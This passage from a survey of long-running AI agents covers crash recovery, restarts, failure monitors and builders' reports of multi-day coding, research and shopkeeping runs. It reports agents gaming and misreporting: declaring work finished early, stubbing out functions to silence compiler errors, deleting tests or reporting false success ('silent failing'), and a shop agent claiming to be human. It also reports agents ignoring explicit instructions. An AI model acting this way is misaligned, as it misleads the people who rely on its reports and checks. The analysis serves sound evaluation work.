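This leaves out trials where the agent couldn't do the task even without a fault.

In the main study, two small Llama models attempted 12 workflows, both normally and with the service's reply lost after the request had succeeded. They completed 83.5% of the normal runs and recovered from the lost reply in 46.7% of the trials where the normal run had succeeded. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2% of the normal runs but recovered in only 21.5% of such trials with simple retries. Keys raised their recovery rate to 33.2% when only three of the 12 workflows supported them, and to 97.2% when all did.

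The simple retry rule, which resends any failed call up to three times, probably accounts for much of the newer models' poor recovery. Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicated an effect in 66% of these trials, but in 14% of LIMBO runs with faults that a check could resolve. The tasks differ, but in LIMBO the model could also investigate first and had instructions to act exactly once.

The timing of the fault matters too. The next table gives the two newer models' recovery rates on four workflows that involve several changes.

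| Method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Keys where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Even a fault that changed nothing made about a quarter of otherwise successful agents fail. Relative to that baseline, checking first removed nearly all the extra harm from a lost reply. It helped much less with half-finished changes, and the whole 26% came from one workflow, a cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new version was already running and only had to switch traffic to it. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked further commands, and the recovery method could not remove it.

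With only 12 workflows, the benefit of any one method is uncertain. The main study found that keys raised recovery by 10.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 24. Repeating each workflow 20 times does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the repeats don't measure recovery on other workflows.

Neither benchmark tests the crash described at the start of this section. LIMBO's agents remember what they tried to do. UndoBench defines a crash between a service's reply and the next saved state, but its test software couldn't reproduce one faithfully. Such a crash may be worse than a lost reply, because the restored agent has no error message indicating that something needs checking.

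### Rollback and compensation

**Rollback** returns an agent to a checkpoint. **Compensation** is a new action, such as refunding a payment, that reverses an effect the agent has caused. Rollback can repair the agent's own files and context, but effects on other systems need compensation, and some may be impossible to reverse.

| Effect | Rollback | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edit to a file in the checkpoint | Restores the file | Edit the file again |
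| Renamed account in a shared directory | Leaves it renamed | Rename it, though others may have relied on the wrong name |
| Duplicate payment | Leaves the money spent | Refund it, though the customer may already have missed another payment |
| Email to the wrong person | Leaves it sent | Send a correction, though the person may have read the first one |
| Deletion of the only copy of some data | Recovers nothing outside the checkpoint | Nothing |

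Rollback can cause an agent to repeat an action. If an agent pays an invoice and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, its restored history shows the invoice as unpaid, so it may pay again. Wang and colleagues note that agents restored by current rollback systems can repeat completed actions. A developer can prevent this by keeping a record of external effects that rollback doesn't erase, or by reusing the original idempotency keys.

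Compensation can also fail if the agent doesn't know that the effect occurred. A crash during a refund leaves the same uncertainty as a crash during the payment, so the refund needs its own key. Sah and colleagues left rollback and compensation out of their comparison, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a payment company's servers and partly because their agents had no prepared reverse actions. UndoBench therefore doesn't measure how often either method works. The harness has to check or ask before any action that can't be reversed.

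### Restarting runs that stray

If the agent's plan is wrong, a restored agent will probably follow it again, but a fresh run may choose a better one. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for signs that a run should be started afresh, using Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and software tasks. Each of 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the different outcomes.

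Lee compared the tools that the successful and failed runs used. The canonical set $C$ for a task contains the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. If a run uses the set of tools $T$, its adherence is

$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}.$$

For example, a run that uses three of the four canonical tools and one other tool scores 3/5, or 0.60. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same task by the same model. A call to a non-canonical tool also raised the probability that the next call would be non-canonical by 22.7 percentage points.

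Lee concludes that straying from the canonical tools causes failure, but nobody assigned the tools at random, so an agent may try unusual tools because the usual ones have already failed. The timing fits this explanation, since there was no clear gap in adherence halfway through the runs and only a small one at three-quarters.

Lee didn't restart any runs, but estimated that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that the new runs would match the adherence of successful runs, which is optimistic. The average success rate across the 515 combinations was about 49%, so an ordinary fresh run would gain only four or five points.

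Such a restart also uses about 1.75 runs' worth of work and throws away many runs that would have succeeded. If someone can reliably check the result and failed runs leave nothing harmful behind, it would be better to let the flagged runs finish and repeat only the failures. At the same success rates, this would take about 1.55 runs per task and succeed about 72% of the time.

### Measuring when a restart helps

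Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured when a restart would pay off. They replayed 47 failed bug-fixing runs by a Qwen agent and continued each run many times from different points. This gave them $V(h_t)$, the chance of success if the agent continues after step $t$ with history $h_t$. They compared it with $R(x, B-t)$, the chance that a fresh run of task $x$ succeeds within the $B-t$ steps left in the budget. A restart makes sense when

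$$R(x, B-t) - V(h_t) \ge \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest gain worth acting on. If an agent has 40 steps left and a 10% chance of success, for instance, it should restart if a fresh run would succeed within 40 steps 30% of the time.

Restarting at the measured points raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57% in calculations from recorded runs. Shen and colleagues report that real restarts confirmed the advantage. Restarting instead where a language model had marked the first mistake lowered the success rate by three to eight percentage points.

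This matters for the studies of first mistakes in the previous section. The agent's chance of success didn't drop at two-thirds of the steps that the models marked. A wrong step can do little harm because the agent would often have recovered from it, and restarting there discards useful work. The two judges based on GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, so a controller that relied on them would often restart runs that were going well.

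Measuring one failed run took an average of 331 continuations, so this method needs too much computation for everyday use. Developers could instead use replays before deployment to train a controller that needs less computation. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) describes such a method, which tries continuing, intervening and quitting from the same point. Even a perfect controller would be of limited use on Shen and colleagues' tasks. Of 150 tasks, the agent solved 77 in all eight attempts and 28 in none, so on most tasks a restart is either unnecessary or useless.

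A fresh run also needs the old run's idempotency keys. Without them, an onboarding agent that restarts in its second week would create the accounts and send the emails again.

### Bad runs and hard tasks

A monitor that recognized a failing run early could decide when to stop or restart the agent. Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *Strained Coherence*, tested one possible warning sign, which is that an agent notices a conflict and carries on without resolving it. One agent had to reconstruct a network in which a node called U had no incoming links. Its algorithm returned two links into U, and the agent wrote that this contradicted the requirement. It then reversed the two links without asking why the algorithm had produced them, and the run failed.

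Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for this pattern in 44 runs by a Qwen agent. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). But counting words such as "however" and "wait" did almost as well. Of the runs with many such words, 90% failed, compared with 39% of the rest. On a second model, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that could be due to chance.

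The monitor's first flag also came late in failed runs, typically 84% of the way through, so stopping there saves little work. The monitor missed 13 of the 28 failures, so an unflagged run still needs checking. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the flags may partly reflect how hard a task is.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much differences in task difficulty can affect a monitor's score. Researchers often score a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Suppose an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A monitor that ignores what happens during a run and rates every attempt at the second task as riskier scores 0.90 overall. Within either task it scores 0.5, no better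 than chance, because it gives every attempt the same rating.

The same thing happens in large collections of runs. Among 80,036 runs of the coding harness SWE-agent, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 overall. A predictor that used the first five turns of the current run scored 0.69 overall, but 0.54 when it compared runs of the same task by the same model. With the first 20 turns, the same-task, same-model score was 0.65. In another collection of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, that score was still about 0.5 after 20 turns.

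An early warning therefore mostly indicates that the task is hard. It is useful for choosing which jobs to give an agent, but it is a poor reason to restart an attempt. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' simulations, stopping runs early helped only when the monitor scored about 0.84 to 0.93 within a task, while real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Using the same number of tokens on tasks the agent was more likely to solve worked better.

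Some monitors trained for this purpose may do better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe FailFast–RestartSmart, whose training includes successful and failed runs of the same task. It reportedly cut token use by 15% to 20% while wrongly flagging 5% of successful runs. They also cite a critic that predicted failure well, but its interventions lowered the success rate by disrupting runs that would have succeeded. On a week-long job, a false alarm can throw away days of work if it triggers a restart, but takes only a few minutes to deal with if it just prompts a person to look at the run.

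## What builders report from runs of hours to weeks

Most of the runs in the benchmarks and recovery tests lasted minutes, or at most a few hours. Several companies have published accounts of longer runs, in which agents wrote whole applications or rewrote a large program in another programming language. These accounts describe in detail what went wrong and what the builders changed in response. They are much less informative about how often such runs succeed, because each company chose which runs to describe and usually described only one of each kind. Most of the companies also sell the agents or tools they used.

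### A feature list and a progress log

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for building web applications over many sessions. Without it, even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop on the Claude Agent SDK with automatic compaction, couldn't build a production-quality application from a short prompt such as "build a clone of claude.ai". The runs failed in two main ways. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that a lot was already working and declare the job done.

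Anthropic's answer was to use the first session for preparation. An "initializer" agent, which differs from the later agents only in the prompt it starts with, expands the user's request into a list of features. For the copy of claude.ai it wrote more than 200, each with steps for testing it, and marked them all as failing. Every later session takes one feature from the list, builds it, tests it and records what it did. Limiting each session to one feature stopped agents from attempting the whole application at once, and the other parts address four more specific failures:

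| Failure | What the first session prepares | What later sessions do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declares the project finished too early | A list of all the features | Read the list and choose one unfinished feature |
| The agent leaves behind bugs or work that nobody can follow | A Git repository and a progress log | Read both and test the basic functions, then commit the new code and update the log at the end |
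| The agent marks a feature as finished without proper testing | Test steps for each feature | Try the feature in a browser before marking it as passing |
| The agent spends time working out how to start the application | A startup script | Read the script at the start |

The agent can use the Git history to undo a bad change and return to code that worked. The test at the start of each session catches damage that the agent missed in an earlier session. In the claude.ai copy, the agent opened a chat, sent a message and checked for a reply before starting anything new.

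Some of these safeguards depend on the agent following instructions. The prompt forbids it to delete or edit tests, and Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it than a text document. But the agent can still change the file, much as Google's onboarding agent could skip a step that only the prompt required. Anthropic's agent also decides when a feature passes. A stricter harness would prevent the agent from editing the list and update a feature's status only after a separate program had run the tests.

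Anthropic writes that browser testing dramatically improved the results, but the agents couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used them tended to have more bugs. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) notes that Anthropic gives no quantitative measure of success, so it's unclear how many applications the harness finished. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working version of the harness in an evening with a short script and a JSON file, but says that making it secure and able to recover from crashes is harder.

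### Stopping early near the context limit

Starting each session with an empty history (a context reset) also helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early when it was near what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) calls this "context anxiety" and reports that compaction wasn't enough to prevent it, because the same agent continues and may still stop early. Context resets worked, but each one uses extra tokens and time, and the new agent has to reconstruct anything the handoff leaves out.

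With Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the resets and ran the whole build as one session with compaction. Accounts differ on when the problem went away. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, place the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At Cursor, Wilson Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, also found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, though not necessarily because its window was filling up. (This isn't the Lin who described the design of Google's ADK.)

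Developers should therefore test for early stopping with their own model and task. They could run the agent on the same long list of features several times with resets and several times without, and count the features left unfinished each time it stops.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's 2026 harness has three agents. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product description. It avoids technical detail because an early mistake would carry over into everything built on it. The generator writes the program one feature at a time. The evaluator uses the running program in a browser, as a user would, and grades its product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator gets a description of the problems and has to fix them.

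Before the generator writes code for a feature, it proposes what to build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on what counts as done. For the level editor in one program, they settled on 27 criteria. In the earlier design, the agent that built a feature also decided whether it passed.

Anthropic separated these roles because agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it, even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real bugs, then decided they weren't important and approved the work, and it rarely tested unusual cases. The engineer who built the harness read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments a person would have made differently, and changed the evaluator's prompt to correct them. After several rounds the grades were reasonable, though the evaluator still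 missed small layout faults and bugs in features that were harder to reach.

An evaluator that can run the program has an advantage over the ones Rahman and colleagues tested, which had only the record of a run. It can press a key and check whether the character on the screen moves. Prabaker and Wilson's team also tried giving the evaluator the generator's record of its work, but preferred a structured handoff that left out this record, because reading the generator's reasoning can give the evaluator the same mistaken confidence.

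### The game maker and the music program

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, by giving them the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200.

The single agent's program looked complete, but its games were unplayable because the characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The character in the harness's program moved, but it overlapped with a platform it had jumped onto and got stuck at a wall it couldn't jump over. During the build, the evaluator had caught several bugs that a screenshot wouldn't reveal. For example, a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. Requests to reorder the frames of an animation also failed, because the server read the word "reorder" in the address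 as a frame number.

This comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because Anthropic describes only one run of each kind, and the harness also had a planner and a far larger budget. $200 would have paid for 22 runs of the single agent. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a playable game, there would be about a 90% chance of getting at least one. Someone would have had to try all 22 games to find it, and it would probably have had fewer features than the harness's program. A fairer test would give both systems the same budget and repeat each several times.

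The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer went on to remove one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the generator no longer had to work feature by feature, and the evaluator graded the program only after each long build. Anthropic tested this version by asking for a music production program that runs in the browser:

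| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 9 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 7 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 10 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

After the agent had been building for more than two hours, the evaluator found that several central features were display-only. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no controls. After another hour, the record button still switched on and off without recording anything. If the agent had stopped after the first build, it would have left an impressive program that lacked much of what the plan required.

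The three evaluations together cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. Most of the extra cost came from the repairs, at about $43. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the program would build a drum track but not that the track sounded good. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought the music was poor.

### Harness parts that expire

Anthropic concludes that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do on its own, and that these assumptions go out of date. It had used context resets because it expected the model to stop early, and feature-by-feature work because it expected the model to lose track during a long build. Anthropic kept the planner because, without it, the generator attempted less and produced a program with fewer features.

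The evaluator is worth its cost only on some tasks, and Anthropic recommends it for work the current model can't do reliably alone. This advice is hard to follow because a developer who has stopped checking the agent's work can't easily notice when a task is too hard for it. It would probably be wise to keep running the evaluator on a random sample of jobs.

Some parts of a harness, such as idempotency keys and stored logs, should remain useful even after models stop needing context resets, because the problems they address aren't caused by a weakness of the model. In Li's experiments, even a very capable agent couldn't tell by checking whether a request that had timed out would take effect later. A better model also won't know what an earlier session did unless something recorded it.

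Anthropic's evidence on which parts are still needed is thin because the company doesn't report how many runs it used to judge each removal, and it changed models during the process. Prabaker and Wilson add that the complete pattern mainly suits new projects, unless developers customize and test it heavily for an existing one. They didn't name an internal tool that the harness had built from start to finish when an audience member asked about production use.

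### Twenty agents with the output of two or three

In experiments published in January 2026, Cursor ran many more agents at once, letting groups of them work on the same code for up to several weeks. At first all the agents were equals and coordinated through a shared file, where each one checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor added a lock that let only one agent change the file at a time.

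Agents held the lock too long or did not release it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without it. Lin reports that even when the lock worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because most were waiting.

If each agent needs ten minutes for a task and holds a shared lock for four of them, at most one agent can finish every four minutes, however many are running. That is the output of two and a half agents that never had to wait. Ordinary programs usually hold a lock for a fraction of a second, but an agent may have to call a model several times before releasing one.

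Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes instead. Work went on for long periods without progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for hard problems or for making a whole feature work.

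The next version gave agents different roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks and can start further planners for particular areas. Each worker takes one task, finishes it and submits the result without coordinating with other workers. Because its job is that one task, it can no longer choose something easier. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Cursor also tried an "integrator" that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but removed it because it held up the other agents and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

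According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems and allowed hundreds of workers to run at once. He says that planners still don't resume when their tasks finish, some agents run for far too long, and the system still needs periodic fresh starts because agents drift or fixate on one approach. Lin doesn't give an output figure for the new system that can be compared with the one for twenty agents with locks.

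### Did the browser work?

The best-known result of these experiments is a web browser. Agents worked on it for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin shows a screenshot and links to the source code, but doesn't report whether the code builds from a fresh copy or how many websites it displays correctly. The amount of code is weak evidence that the browser works, since the agents in SlopCodeBench wrote a lot of unnecessary code.

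Gorman (2026) writes in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* that the browser didn't work, and neither did a C compiler from a similar experiment with Claude Code. Gorman gives no build log or test result for either program, so this account is no better supported than the claim of success. An outsider could check the browser by building it on a clean machine and running public tests for web standards. They would have to specify the exact version, because code that hundreds of agents are changing may build at one moment and fail the next.

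Two of Cursor's other runs provide better evidence, because the agents changed products that people already maintained. One run replaced Solid with React, both libraries for building web interfaces, in Cursor's own code. The change took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. It passed Cursor's automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. In the other run, an agent rewrote a video renderer in the programming language Rust and made it 25 times faster. Cursor merged that code into the product.

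### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a widely used JavaScript runtime that works outside the browser and includes tools for building and testing applications. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and they kept finding memory leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents took 11 days to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many of these bugs. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents used a prerelease version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

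Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. A second document listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One agent translated each file, two others reviewed the translation for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers were told to assume that the code was wrong and, as in Anthropic's harness, didn't see the translator's reasoning.

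The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran Git commands that set aside or deleted the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided 64 agents among four copies. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of that code worked yet.

The next job was to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents suppressed the errors by replacing functions with empty stubs, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within hours.

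The agents then worked through Bun's test suite. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all six platforms, after checking that the tests were really running. The agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests. At public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

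Sumner writes that Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun in June. Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy and found a Bun version number newer than any public release at the time, which supports Sumner's claim. The switch shows that Anthropic trusts the new version enough to ship it to customers, but not that the version is free of errors.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which the port broke something that had worked before. In one, the new code set the size of a storage block to a placeholder value of 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right number, but none did. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit. The reviewers and more than a million automated checks had missed the error.

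Another regression appeared only in release builds, the versions that go to users. Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but Rust removes that code from release builds. One such check contained a step that Bun needed to update a web page while a developer edits it, so that step was missing from the release build.

### What the old program supplied

Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, read their output for problems and changed their instructions, so the port doesn't show that agents can now build large programs unattended. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team got some sleep. Nobody was supervising them during those hours, but the compiler was checking every fix.

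Agents could also find answers in the old program to most of the questions that a new project leaves open. They could read the Zig version to see what a function should do in an unusual case. The work was already divided into 1,448 pieces that fit together, whereas Anthropic's planner and Cursor's planners had to divide the work themselves. Reviewers could compare two versions of the same code instead of judging whether a design was good.

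Most importantly, Bun already had a large test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. People had built it over years of finding and fixing bugs, so it didn't reflect the agents' misunderstandings. In a new project, agents usually write both the program and the tests, so if an agent misunderstands a requirement, its tests may well confirm the mistake. The criteria that Anthropic's generator and evaluator agree on have the same weakness, since both agents use the same model and rely on the same plan.

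The tests also let agents recover from mistakes long after making them. An agent with a 99% chance of translating each file perfectly would get all 1,448 right only about once in two million attempts, but the compiler and the tests kept finding errors for about eight more days, and the agents kept fixing them. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents also recovered far more often when fixing bugs than when working at a command line, possibly because tests gave them this kind of feedback.

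Gergely concludes that a similar project needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Few new applications start with the first two. The port also did not show how agents would handle years of changing requirements, because its goal was to keep Bun's behavior and structure the same.

### HumanLayer's abandoned code

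HumanLayer, which makes tools for programming with agents, had agents develop software for three or four months in what it called a lightly supervised software factory. The team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. *Dex Horthy*, the Agentic AI Foundation's September 2026 profile of HumanLayer's founder, describes the experiment.

HumanLayer's code grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines and included a very complicated system of four processes that communicated in several different ways. The company eventually abandoned all of it. Horthy attributes the problem to agents imitating the existing code they read, so each bad pattern makes more bad code likely. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that models make more errors when their history contains errors, but here the errors are in the files, where a context reset can't remove them.

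HumanLayer's program was less than a tenth the size of Bun, so size alone doesn't explain why HumanLayer's project failed and Bun's succeeded. The agents at HumanLayer had no finished program to copy. The team also chose not to correct them, which makes the experiment a good test of whether agents clean up after themselves but a poor guide to what happens when an engineer reviews the design every week. The profile omits the models' names and includes no comparison with a supervised project.

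Horthy also ran newer models on six SlopCodeBench problems. The best two passed 10 of 30 stages, and all the models accumulated defects, though Horthy cautions that the sample is too small to be conclusive. Horthy's company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells tools that keep engineers in charge of design and code quality. But it has published one of the few detailed accounts of a long run that the builders themselves call a failure. Companies have little reason to publish such accounts, so failures are probably more common than the published ones suggest.

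### Runs that fail without anyone noticing

Gorman, who trains programmers, argues that many apparent successes are undetected failures, and calls this "silent failing". An agent makes a mistake, reports success and continues, and later work builds on the mistake. It may delete a failing test or write a function that returns the exact answer the test expects. Gorman reports that when agents did seem to have run without intervention, they hadn't done the work reliably. Gorman names only two cases, the browser and the compiler, and doesn't give the number of runs examined.

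Several builders describe the same behavior in their own agents. Anthropic's generator left a record button that recorded nothing, and Sumner's agents replaced functions with stubs. A separate evaluator caught the first problem by using the program, and an engineer caught the second by reading the output. Sumner's checks also cover some of the tricks that worry Gorman, since the port didn't remove any tests.

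Silent failures don't show up as failures in the usual measures of autonomy and may even improve the scores. ZenML also summarizes a project in which agents spent two weeks building a document editor called Memo and completed 88% of the code changes without human intervention. A change with a hidden bug counts toward the 88% if nobody noticed the bug in time to intervene.

Gorman concludes that there is no corroborated evidence of reliable long runs without supervision. Sumner watched the Bun port closely, and Cursor's migration still needed review, so neither is a counterexample. Gorman also suspects that no similar technology will ever run reliably for long periods without supervision, but failures of current agents are weak evidence for that. In Vending-Bench, early models often broke down within months of simulated time, while the best recent ones keep working for a full simulated year.

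Gorman recommends mutation testing for finding hidden faults. A program makes small deliberate errors in the code, such as changing a plus to a minus, and runs the tests after each one. If the tests still pass, they would also miss that error if an agent made it. Suppose the tests catch 950 of 1,000 such errors. An agent's own mistakes may be harder or easier to catch, but the 50 they missed show which parts of the program a person should check before trusting the result of an overnight run.

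## Deployed agents and work they were not built for

Ordinary software work gives an agent weaker versions of the help that the Bun port had. Tests indicate whether a change works, and version control such as Git can undo a bad one. Most of the files that matter are in the repository's folder, and most mistakes stay there. A developer usually reviews the result before it reaches anyone else.

Coding agents can try things and fail because these conditions make it easy to recover from a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues describe a newer kind of workspace that also includes browsers, calendars, documents and databases, where recovery can be much harder. An agent that deletes the wrong file from a repository can usually restore it with one command. The same agent, running in the same loop but connected to a mailbox, may have no way to undo a deletion and no test to detect that the email mattered.

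### Research without a test suite

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to judge agents' research, because no program can decide whether a research paper answers its question. They took the central questions of two machine learning papers that weren't yet public, so that agents couldn't look up the answers, and gave each question to an agent. Researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same problems, then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

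One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tabular data can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, rented GPUs and web access. Both ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works with models from several companies.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. The agents did better than most of the project's collaborators had expected. In a survey beforehand, nine of 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

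The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped them when the results were weak, and settled for something less interesting. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

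A sub-agent that saw only the finished paper reviewed each draft, and in about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms overlapped heavily with those the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more useful. One outside reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others, and both agents cited its favorable verdict in their final reports.

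A failing test usually points to a specific behavior that the agent can fix and recheck within minutes. The AI reviews listed a fatal flaw in the data alongside a dozen small complaints, and the agents treated them all as equally important. The reviews may also be unreliable. Both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognizes good research or rejects everything.

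The agents could also start over by giving the problem to a sub-agent with an empty history. They routinely used sub-agents for other jobs but rarely for this. Being able to undo work doesn't help an agent that fails to recognize when it should. The experiment may have made this worse, because it required the agents to produce a paper and didn't let them report failure.

Both agents also stopped following explicit instructions as the runs went on. Both ignored the rules about exploration and wrote papers over the nine-page limit, and only one used the paid review it had been given. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to context lost in compaction. Another possible cause is the OpenClaw bug, which forced the harness to reset the session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, with context lost each time. A short script could have enforced the page limit without relying on the model's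 memory, by counting the pages and rejecting a paper that was too long.

To check whether OpenClaw was the cause, the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent read its instructions from a file on every turn, and its paper had much the same weaknesses. It also managed its budget badly. The first two agents left more than half of their money for model calls unspent, while this one spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

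Two questions and three main runs are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers makes it less likely that the setup was too weak. In it, an older model, Opus 4.6, also in OpenClaw, built and released an iPhone app on its own.

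### A shop full of difficult customers

A programmer who instructs a coding agent normally wants the program to work, but customers who message a shopkeeping agent may want things for free.

Anthropic and Andon Labs, which made Vending-Bench, had an AI agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. In the first phase, in 2025, the agent, called Claudius and running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock and set the prices. It lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

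Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the project's second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, check suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. A person still had to approve its purchases. The business improved a great deal, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. The business also opened machines in New York and London.

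Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making the agent follow procedures. Claudius used to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, its prompt required it to research both before answering. This partly substitutes for a test, since the agent has to check its guess against outside information before promising anything.

A second agent, which acted as the company's chief executive, was a less effective check. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the business still gave away revenue. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared its weaknesses.

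Claudius also kept accepting claims it couldn't verify. An employee said, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir" after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir was the company's actual chief executive. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

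Anthropic changed the model, tools, prompts and set of agents during the project, so its results don't show how much each change helped. Anthropic also notes that its employee customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so Claudius may have faced less pressure than before.

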